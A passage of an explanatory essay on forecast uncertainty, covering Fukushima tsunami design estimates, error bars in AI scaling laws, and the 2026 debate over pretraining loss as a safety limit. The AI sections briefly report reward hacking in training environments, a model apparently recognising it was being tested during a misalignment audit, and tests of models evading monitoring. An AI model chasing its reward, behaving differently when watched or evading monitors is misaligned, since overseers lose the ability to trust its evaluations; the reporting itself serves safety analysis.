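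There were good reasons to expect something larger. Four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more had struck in the previous century, all in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. After one of them devastated the coasts of the Indian Ocean in 2004, several studies suggested that any subduction zone might produce a magnitude 9.

Japan's own records also showed that a magnitude 9 was a realistic possibility, although they could not have revealed the all-time maximum. Zöller and colleagues applied their method to a catalogue that began in the year 684, using only earthquakes up to 30 years before Tohoku. They found a 7% chance of a magnitude 9 somewhere in Japan during those 30 years, and a 95% upper bound of 9.15. They made the calculation after the event, and point out that an analyst who knows the answer could choose the period and the confidence level to fit.

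### The design tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake set off a tsunami that reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant about 40 minutes later. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had made several estimates of the largest tsunami that could hit the plant. The heights below come from the National Research Council and are relative to the local reference sea level.

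| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 onwards | Waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m, flooding land up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation based on the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
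| 2011 | The actual tsunami | Flooded land up to 15.5 m |

Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, explain why the 2002 method gave such a low figure. The method split the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and assigned each a maximum based on an earthquake in its own history. TEPCO's calculations for the plant then used earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5. Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that the company should have assumed a much larger earthquake could strike anywhere along the coast, since such earthquakes had happened nearby.

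An ordinary safety factor would not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu note that standards call for a factor of 1.5 on earthquake shaking and ask why TEPCO had nothing similar for floods. Multiplying 6.1 metres by 1.5 gives 9.2 metres, still below the 10-metre ground level around the four lowest reactors. TEPCO had lowered that ground from about 30 metres during construction, partly to make it easier to deliver equipment and pump seawater. The tsunami disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, many of them in basements, and three reactor cores suffered severe damage.

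The older evidence came from the Jogan tsunami, which flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, in 869. A catalogue published in 1974 estimated the earthquake that caused it at about magnitude 8.6. By 2001, geologists had found signs that tsunamis of this kind came every 800 to 1,100 years. TEPCO's surveys found deposits, which it took to be from 869, up to 4 metres above sea level north of the plant, but none to the south.

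TEPCO told the National Research Council committee that it had not acted on the 2008 trials because there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the government nor the engineering society assumed a large tsunami source there, and nobody had settled where the Jogan earthquake had occurred. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* quotes a spokesman as saying the company had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

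The company's point about the uncertainty was reasonable. The trial that came closest to the actual flood used an earthquake with about a sixteenth of Tohoku's seismic moment, so the match was partly luck. But the lack of a local record was a weak reason to wait. If such events happen at random about once in 1,000 years, a 400-year record has a 67% chance of containing none. A government research body had also concluded in 2002 that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench.

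The National Research Council committee found TEPCO's lack of urgency "puzzling", because the company had responded quickly to new information about shaking. After an earthquake in 2007, it added an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire suppression system that could inject water into the reactors. But it responded to the tsunami figures by asking for more studies. The committee thought that raising the generators and batteries, sealing doorways or keeping backup equipment on higher ground might have limited the damage, even if water had still got in. The Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission, NAIIC, called the accident man-made and said it could have been foreseen.

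The Onagawa plant, which belongs to a different company, was closer to the epicentre and met a tsunami about 13 metres high. In 1968, its planners used the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 to estimate a likely maximum of only about 3 metres. They also considered the larger tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights they did not know, and set the site's elevation at 14.8 metres. The coast sank by a metre in the earthquake, leaving less than a metre to spare, but all three reactors shut down safely. A later study applied the engineering society's 2002 method to Onagawa, assuming earthquakes of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6, and estimated a tsunami height of 13.6 metres. The same method could therefore give a reasonable answer when the engineers allowed for a larger earthquake.

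Japanese officials have since assumed much larger events elsewhere. The newspaper Dawn reported that a government panel considered a magnitude 9.0 earthquake in the Nankai trough, off the country's southern coast, and found that the tsunami could exceed 34 metres. The official maximum from 2003 had been less than 20 metres.

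## The Chinchilla scaling law and the width of its error bars

Unlike seismologists, who have to wait for large earthquakes to get data on them, AI developers can train a series of small models, measure how their error falls as they grow, and extend the trend to a model that nobody has trained yet. The fitted trend is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build and how much data to buy. A good central estimate is often enough for those decisions, but a safety margin also depends on how far the next model's error could be from the trend.

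Scaling laws usually predict pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting unseen text before any later training. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A lower loss means better prediction, but how a fall in loss translates into new abilities is a separate problem.

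### The formula and how analysts fit it

The best-known scaling law is named after Chinchilla, a language model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the extra loss from limited size by 21%, because 2^−0.34 is 0.79.

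Analysts fit the formula by choosing values of E, A, a, B and b that bring its predicted losses close to the measured ones. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard procedure. For each training run, the analyst takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss. The penalty grows with the square of the difference below 0.001, but only in proportion to the difference above that, so that a few odd runs do not dominate. The misfit is the average penalty across runs.

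An optimiser then adjusts the five numbers to reduce the misfit. It can only move towards a lower misfit, so it can get stuck in one of many local minima. The analyst therefore runs it from thousands of starting points and keeps the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the original grid of 5 × 6 × 6 × 5 × 5 = 4,500 starting points by rule of thumb. This procedure does not show how close the best result is to the true minimum.

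### The 2022 fit and its correction

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted their scaling law to more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce that fit. They did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed it from a published chart. The last two rows of this table apply each fit to Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

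| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss above the floor | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their estimates of how much of that loss further scaling could remove differ by more than a third.

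The published error bars were a bigger problem. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must trade model size (N) against data (D). The predicted loss is lowest when model size grows as compute to the power b/(a + b). Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent at about 0.46. To get an interval, they refitted the formula to many random subsets of their runs, and 80% of the resulting exponents fell between 0.454 and 0.455.

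Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, but the Chinchilla team had probably done fewer than 500. Since the width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, it was too narrow by a factor of about 35. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that this happened because the optimiser stopped too early during the refits. An optimiser that barely moves from its starting point gives nearly the same estimate for every subset of the data, even when the data leave the true value uncertain.

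The refit raised the exponent to about 0.51. For Chinchilla's training budget, the old fit implied a best size of about 40 billion parameters, and the new one implies about 70 billion. The team built a model of that size because two other methods in the same paper had supported it. The practical advice to train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter therefore survived, even though the interval around one of its supporting estimates was badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite later work that also found this ratio fairly robust.

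### A small error in an exponent

Even an honest interval for an exponent can leave a very wide range of outcomes. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write the loss above the floor as a function of a single resource, such as compute:

L − E = K × C^(−α)

K is a constant, C is compute and α is the exponent. Turning the formula around gives the compute needed to reach a chosen excess loss, ε:

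C = (K/ε)^(1/α)

When α is small, the power 1/α is large and magnifies any error in the loss. If α is 0.05, the power is 20, so a 1% difference in excess loss corresponds to a 22% difference in compute (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22).

Suppose a developer estimates the exponent at 0.05, with a standard error of 0.005, so the 95% range is 0.0402 to 0.0598. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer knows the floor and the present loss exactly. On the central curve, 1,000 times more compute leaves 71% of today's excess loss. The third column of the table gives the compute at which each curve reaches that level.

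| Exponent | Excess loss left at 1,000 times the compute | Compute needed to reach 71% | Compute needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0598 | 66% | 322 times | 108,000 times |
| 0.0500 | 71% | 1,000 times | 1.05 million times |
| 0.0402 | 76% | 5,390 times | 31 million times |

The uncertainty in loss looks modest, with 66 to 76% of the excess remaining, but it corresponds to a factor of almost 17 in compute.

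Someone deciding whether to pay for the compute will worry about the slow curve, on which 1,000 times more is not nearly enough. The fast curve matters for safety because on it the model reaches the same level with a third of the expected compute. If the developer's compute tripled every year, the model would reach that level in 6.3 years on the central curve and 5.3 on the fast one, so safeguards scheduled by the central curve would be a year late. A 95% range also leaves a 2.5% chance that the true exponent is above the range.

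A real forecast would be less certain than this. Zhao and Ren point out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of how far the forecast extends beyond the pilot runs. The floor is also unknown, and errors in it are correlated with errors in the slope, because a high floor with a steep curve can fit the same runs as a low floor with a shallow one. The Chinchilla refit moved the floor by 0.13, a large change when the whole excess loss is around 0.2.

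### Curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much this trade-off matters for real data, using four published sets of 81 to 149 training runs each. One was a digitised version of the Chinchilla data, and the others came from Meta's Llama 3 models, Apple, and an open project called Marin.

For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in close to the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and recorded the misfit. Then they searched for other values of the formula's five numbers that fit no worse, looking for those that gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run, assuming 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed for a given loss differed between these two extremes by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

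Different curves can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. When an analyst reports only one curve, the choice may depend on something as incidental as the grid of starting points used in the fitting.

These factors may understate or overstate the uncertainty the data leave. The search was local, so it may have missed more extreme curves that fit just as well. But the misfit of the standard fits was between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and a stricter requirement would have ruled out some of the extreme curves. The factor of 146 also covers the whole range between the two ends. If the reported curve lay halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the fast end would need about 12 times less compute than expected, or about 4 times less where the whole factor is 14. These errors are still large for anyone who sets a safety margin by compute.

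Long extrapolations can nevertheless succeed. The Marin project held back seven larger runs, the biggest about 300 times beyond the runs used for fitting, and reported that its scaling laws extrapolated that far. This is good evidence that a well-designed set of runs can support an accurate central estimate. But before the large runs existed, the misfit alone could not have shown which of the curves that fit equally well to trust.

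### The certified envelope

Besides the local search, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions and proves that no near-best curve lies outside it. They call this range a certified prediction envelope.

The algorithm uses a version of the formula in which raising any adjustable number can only raise the predicted loss. It tests a range of values for each number at once, and these ranges form a "box" of possible curves. For each training run, the box's lowest corner gives the lowest prediction and its highest corner gives the highest. If those predictions are 2.0 and 2.2 and the measured loss was 2.5, every curve in the box misses that run by at least 0.3. Adding up these minimum misses gives a lower bound on the misfit of any curve in the box. If that bound is too far above the misfit of the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box.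 Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half.

The algorithm finds the highest possible prediction for a larger model by always examining the remaining box with the highest prediction. It stops when it reaches a box in which every curve fits the data well enough. It finds the lowest possible prediction the same way, but always examines the box with the lowest prediction instead.

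Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a simpler formula, with a floor and one penalty, to ten invented training runs. The runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, and the losses had 2% random noise. Two curves that fit the data almost equally well differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied at 300 times the largest run. At that point, the certified envelope for all curves whose misfit was within 1% of the best ran from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239.

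Because the data were invented, the true loss at that point is known to be 0.045, far below the bottom of the envelope. The true curve reaches 0.120 with about a nineteenth of the compute. The certificate is still correct, since it covers only curves of the assumed form. The true curve joins two power laws at a bend and has no floor, while the near-best curves of the assumed form all flattened out too early. Anyone who had used the envelope as a safety bound would have underestimated the larger model.

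The envelope also leaves out variation between training runs. Each measured loss came from a single run, and a repeat with a different random seed would have given a slightly different loss and so a different envelope. The 1% tolerance is not a probability, so the envelope is not a 95% or 99% interval. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that the best way to define the misfit is unsettled. The three-number example took about two minutes on 60 processor cores, but envelopes for the full Chinchilla formula at a tight tolerance were beyond their computing budget. The results for real data therefore came from a local search without a certificate.

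### Bootstrap intervals

Analysts usually put error bars on a scaling law by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample from the existing training runs, in which some runs appear more than once and others not at all, and refit the formula. After repeating this a few hundred times, they take the middle 95% of the predictions as the interval.

The result is only a confidence interval for the curve, so it leaves out the scatter of individual models around it.

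A bootstrap captures the error in estimating the curve but omits the scatter of individual scores around it, which can be most of the uncertainty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports prediction intervals for benchmark scores that include both. Their width came mainly from the scatter and much less from the estimation error.

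A bootstrap also doesn't measure the error that comes from choosing the wrong formula, because every refit uses the same one. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) tested this choice on nine sets of runs. In one test, they fitted several formulas to the runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of the 10% that used the most. On a set of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the Chinchilla formula's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Its average error in log loss was 0.331, and 95% of the bootstrap refits had an average error between 0.328 and 0.334, so close agreement among the refits did not mean that their predictions were accurate.

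That was a hard test for the formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues had designed for models that see each piece of text only once. The digit networks went through the same data many times. When a model is too large for its data, it can start to memorise them, and its loss on new examples rises. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger N always lowers the loss. Bryant and Liu's own formula adds a penalty for memorising:

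h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

T counts all the examples a model has seen, including repeats, and D counts only the distinct ones. The predicted loss is E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the prediction never rises above L₀. When h is small and the model sees no repeats, this formula behaves much like the Chinchilla formula.

The new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests, and the best alternative's error was usually about 1.5 times as large. Other formulas did better in the remaining two tests, and a developer would not know in advance whether the next model would be another exception.

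The old formula did much better on the Chinchilla data, with a typical error of 2.3%. Even that error is more significant than it sounds, because most of the loss is an irreducible floor. For a model like Chinchilla, 2.3% of the total loss is about 0.045, which is more than a quarter of the loss above that floor in the 2024 refit.

### Conformal intervals

Bryant and Liu propose conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty that remains. The analyst holds back some runs, predicts their results, and sets the width of the interval by how far the predictions missed, rather than by how much the curve moves. The interval then reflects the scatter of individual models, as well as any errors from a poor choice of formula, as long as those errors affected the held-back runs.

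A safety bound has to cover how far a model's loss could fall below its prediction. Suppose the developer has recorded this miss for 19 models. If the next model comes from the same population, its miss is equally likely to take any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so the largest of the 19 recorded misses is a 95% bound. This holds even if the misses aren't normally distributed or the formula is wrong.

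The method needs many runs. A 99% bound takes 99 held-back runs, and a bound with the Eurocodes' 1 in 14,000 chance of failure would take almost 14,000. The largest of Mlodozeniec and Frei's four datasets has 149. Even if the developer could use all 149 for checking and none for fitting, the strictest possible bound would have a 1 in 150 chance of failure.

More importantly, the next model has to resemble the ones held back. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order of the runs, old and new, carries no information about their misses. A model 300 times larger than the rest fails this test, and its miss will probably be larger, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance. The developer can get a better estimate by holding back the largest runs, as Bryant and Liu did. But that measures misses only over a short range at the top of the available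 data, and the forecast may have to extend much further.

A bootstrap relies on the same resemblance, because it only reshuffles old runs. Conformal intervals therefore repair the missing scatter but not the extrapolation.

### Intervals that held up

Some prediction intervals have performed well on held-out models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 open language models, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network predicts how accuracy on each task will develop over the rest, with both a central estimate and a range.

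The range was meant to contain 80% of the actual results and contained 77.6%, even though the tests included model families that were not in the network's training data, one of them with a different architecture. The central estimates had an average error of 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve, even though the curve was given the true future loss.

This is probably the best published evidence that accurate error bars for AI progress are possible, but setting a safety margin is a harder problem. The forecast extends to at most five times the compute already spent, within a run that has already begun. The 77.6% figure also doesn't separate misses above the range from misses below it. If they were evenly split, about 11% of results were above the top of the range. An engineer would not design a structure for a load that will be exceeded one time in nine. Getting the middle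 80% right is also little evidence that a forecast of the top 1% would be accurate.

Cai and colleagues aimed for 95% intervals. Their dataset covered 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families. They assumed that each family has a few hidden skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, which grow with a model's size and training data. To predict a new model's score, they repeatedly drew plausible values for the general trend, then for the family's skills, and then for the score itself. They used the middle 95% of the simulated scores as the interval.

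Nearly all of the intervals contained the actual score. They were also appropriately wide, notably on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning in several steps, because scores on both do not rise steadily with model size. But for each large model in the test, the data already included a smaller one from the same family. Predicting the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from a smaller version is useful, but a new family with a new training method would be a harder test.

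In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for generating artificial curves that reflected their prior belief about which curves are plausible. Some fell smoothly, some had up to three bends, and some rose for a while before falling again. A neural network trained on 1.6 million of these curves learned to extend a partial curve and estimate the uncertainty of the extension.

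On three of four groups of real curves, the stated confidence of Lee and colleagues' method matched the actual results better than that of any rival, but its errors were still large. They scored each method by the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, and their own scored between 0.05 and 0.11. Taken at face value, these scores imply typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. The true gaps may be smaller, because points on the same curve tend to miss together, which can inflate the score if each curve is scored separately.

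The choice of invented curves matters more for safety. When the visible part of a curve was falling, Lee and colleagues trained the network to predict no further bends. They reasoned that "almost anything could happen" after an unforeseen bend, and that allowing for one would make the intervals too wide and the predictions poor. In one test curve they show, the loss turned upwards after a steady fall, and the forecast missed it. Leaving out such surprises is reasonable when planning a budget, but a safety margin has to allow for a sudden bend downwards, like the one that appeared in OpenAI's own loss trend in early 2026.

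## Pretraining loss as a limit on capability

The bend in OpenAI's trend became public on 22 November 2026, when the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its loss record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's record with some objections. A cap on loss would be a very useful upper bound if it also capped what a model can do, because developers would enforce the number instead of trying to predict it.

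### The case for loss

Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the main thing to watch. He measures this progress in log-perplexity, another name for loss.

OpenAI measures pretraining loss on its monorepo, the single store that holds all of the company's code. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who call it their best test because it has never been public, so no model can have memorised it. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss".

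On this test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the proposal as a set of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists Pachocki's reasons for using loss. Loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and it can still measure progress after models reach the top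 scores on ordinary tests. Developers can use it as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. They also know the loss before they begin reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and may carry its own risks.

Kaplan accepts much of this. He calls loss an excellent research tool and thinks it tracks capability much better than training compute does. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under Californian and New York law.

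### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss does not measure any of the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. His main example is OpenAI's models.

His second point is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data differ from what the model saw in training. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look worse on a capability index is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the scores, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie. An inflated loss is a serious problem for a bound because the errors would all understate capability, which is the unsafe direction.

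The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models (the models that pretraining produces). Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase its score. He also gives misalignment scores, where lower is better, from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which may explain part of its good score.

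Kaplan partly concedes a counterargument, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another worry from Anthropic's post, that developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

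Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds several measures of the finished model:

- a broad capability index
- internal tests of whether the model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still has a human in the loop

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's, which both companies have already promised. After training a new frontier model, a developer would also wait some days before using it for research on AI capabilities, to allow time for testing.

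The two proposals are more alike than they appear in the exchange, because Pachocki also proposed basing limits on "other measurements". They differ over which measurement should set the limit. Loss is available early but provides little information about the finished model. A capability index measures the finished model, so it isn't available until that model exists.

### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence on whether a limit on loss also limits capability comes from models with nearly the same loss. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one number. The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses are comparable only within each company.

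| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

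GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in score but by only 0.002 in pretraining loss. A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5.

Anthropic's choice of index hardly matters here. On the public version, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-3.5 at 118.6, GPT-4o at 128.3 (interval 117.9 to 130.6) and o3 at 146.8 (interval 143.9 to 148.9). The score therefore rose about 10 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, while loss fell by almost 0.09, and about 18 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed.

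Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss reflects only the base model's immediate guess at each token, with no room to reason first. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole problems, often writing pages of reasoning before answering, and a program checks the final answer. Training then makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

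Small improvements on each step can greatly improve a model's success rate on problems with many steps. Suppose a base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem about 11% of the time, since 0.8¹⁰ is 0.107. If practice raises each step to 97%, perhaps because the model has learned to check its work, it solves the whole problem about 74% of the time. The recorded loss doesn't change, because the developer measured it before the practice began.

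So a cap on loss does not by itself cap capability. To infer a limit on capability from a limit on loss, a developer would need to know the most that anyone could get out of a base model with that loss, using training methods that may not exist yet. This is a harder version of the elicitation problem. In May 2024, anyone who concluded from GPT-4o that a loss of 0.90 limited models to a score of around 130 would have been wrong within a year.

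A cap might still be useful. The breakthroughs in mathematics came from a model with a loss of about 0.76, after years of reinforcement learning on bases near 0.90 had failed to produce them. This suggests that a better base raises what later training can reach, although the later training had improved too. Loss may also be a tighter limit on the ability to solve problems without visible reasoning, which is important to limit if the main worry is hidden plans.

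### What the old trend predicted

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or about seven times as fast. METR's estimates of this ratio range from 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted.

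Suppose a forecaster had simply extended the first line. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, about nine months after the break, with a loss of 0.761. If that model lies on METR's second line, the two lines met at 0.761 + 0.75 × 0.156, or about 0.878. The old trend then gives this prediction for November:

0.878 − 0.75 × 0.022 ≈ 0.86

The forecast loss was 0.10 too high. The old line did not fall to 0.761 until mid-2031, so the model reached that loss about four and a half years early.

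Error bars would have lowered the value to plan for, but not as far as the 0.732 of OpenAI's unreleased model, which METR had left out of its fit. The earlier OpenAI models typically lie about 0.02 from the old line, so a 95% allowance for scatter would have lowered the value from 0.86 to about 0.83. Including the uncertainty in the slope as well might have lowered it to roughly 0.80.

The choice of slope matters just as much for the next forecast. Starting from the unreleased model, it takes about two and a half months to reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, at the new rate and about seventeen months at the old one.

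### Explanations for the break

The least dramatic explanation is a backlog of research and computing power. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used the computing power it had accumulated. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

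The figures fit the backlog explanation fairly well. Loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.761 in November 2026, an average of 0.041 a year. That is about twice the rate before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. If the backlog explains most of the break, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used it up.

Another explanation is that AI now helps with AI research, in which case the fast decline could continue or speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is relevant, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

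The shape of the curve might also be partly a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data. He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, the loss per token would rise by about 5% for equally good prediction, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on the old scale. Without a correction, that would make the line before 2026 look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the measurement changed again.

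Anthropic's record offers a partial check. Its loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell another 0.025 by the internal model of November, or about 0.043 a year. The rate of decline roughly doubled, though part of that increase may come from comparing an unreleased model with released ones. Anthropic had no long stall like OpenAI's and so no comparable backlog, which explains why its acceleration was so much smaller. But both companies sped up, so a shared cause, such as help from AI, is still possible.

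### No matching break in capability scores

METR found no jump in capability scores to match this fall in loss, either in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. Scores had sped up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes the acceleration on three of four capability measures to reasoning models. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, adds that this speed-up was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, and then by a similar factor of about two. The commenter suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning at different times.

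On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested why the two kinds of measure disagree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they think models differ both in how well the base model predicts the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. Both indices let a model write at length before answering, so a model can score higher by reasoning better over thousands of tokens even if its base model has hardly improved. How much each factor contributes to the performance of OpenAI's models has varied over time.

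This explains the flat years well. It is less convincing for 2026, because the gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow at about the time the gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if a company moved staff and computing power from reasoning to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a possible explanation, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

Pretraining loss is hard to use for setting a safety margin because the relationship between loss and capability keeps changing. A forecaster in 2025 who knew the next year's losses in advance, and used the recent relationship to convert them to capability scores, would have made large errors.

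### Tests near their ceiling

The indices may also have trouble registering an acceleration at the top, because models are becoming too capable for the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length had been doubling every four months, and METR had to add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

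Few people attempt each of the longer tasks, some fail, and when nobody succeeds the researchers have to estimate how long the task would have taken. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves, on which a safety margin depends, were much less certain. A consistent bias as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a ten-hour horizon might really be about 4 hours or 23.

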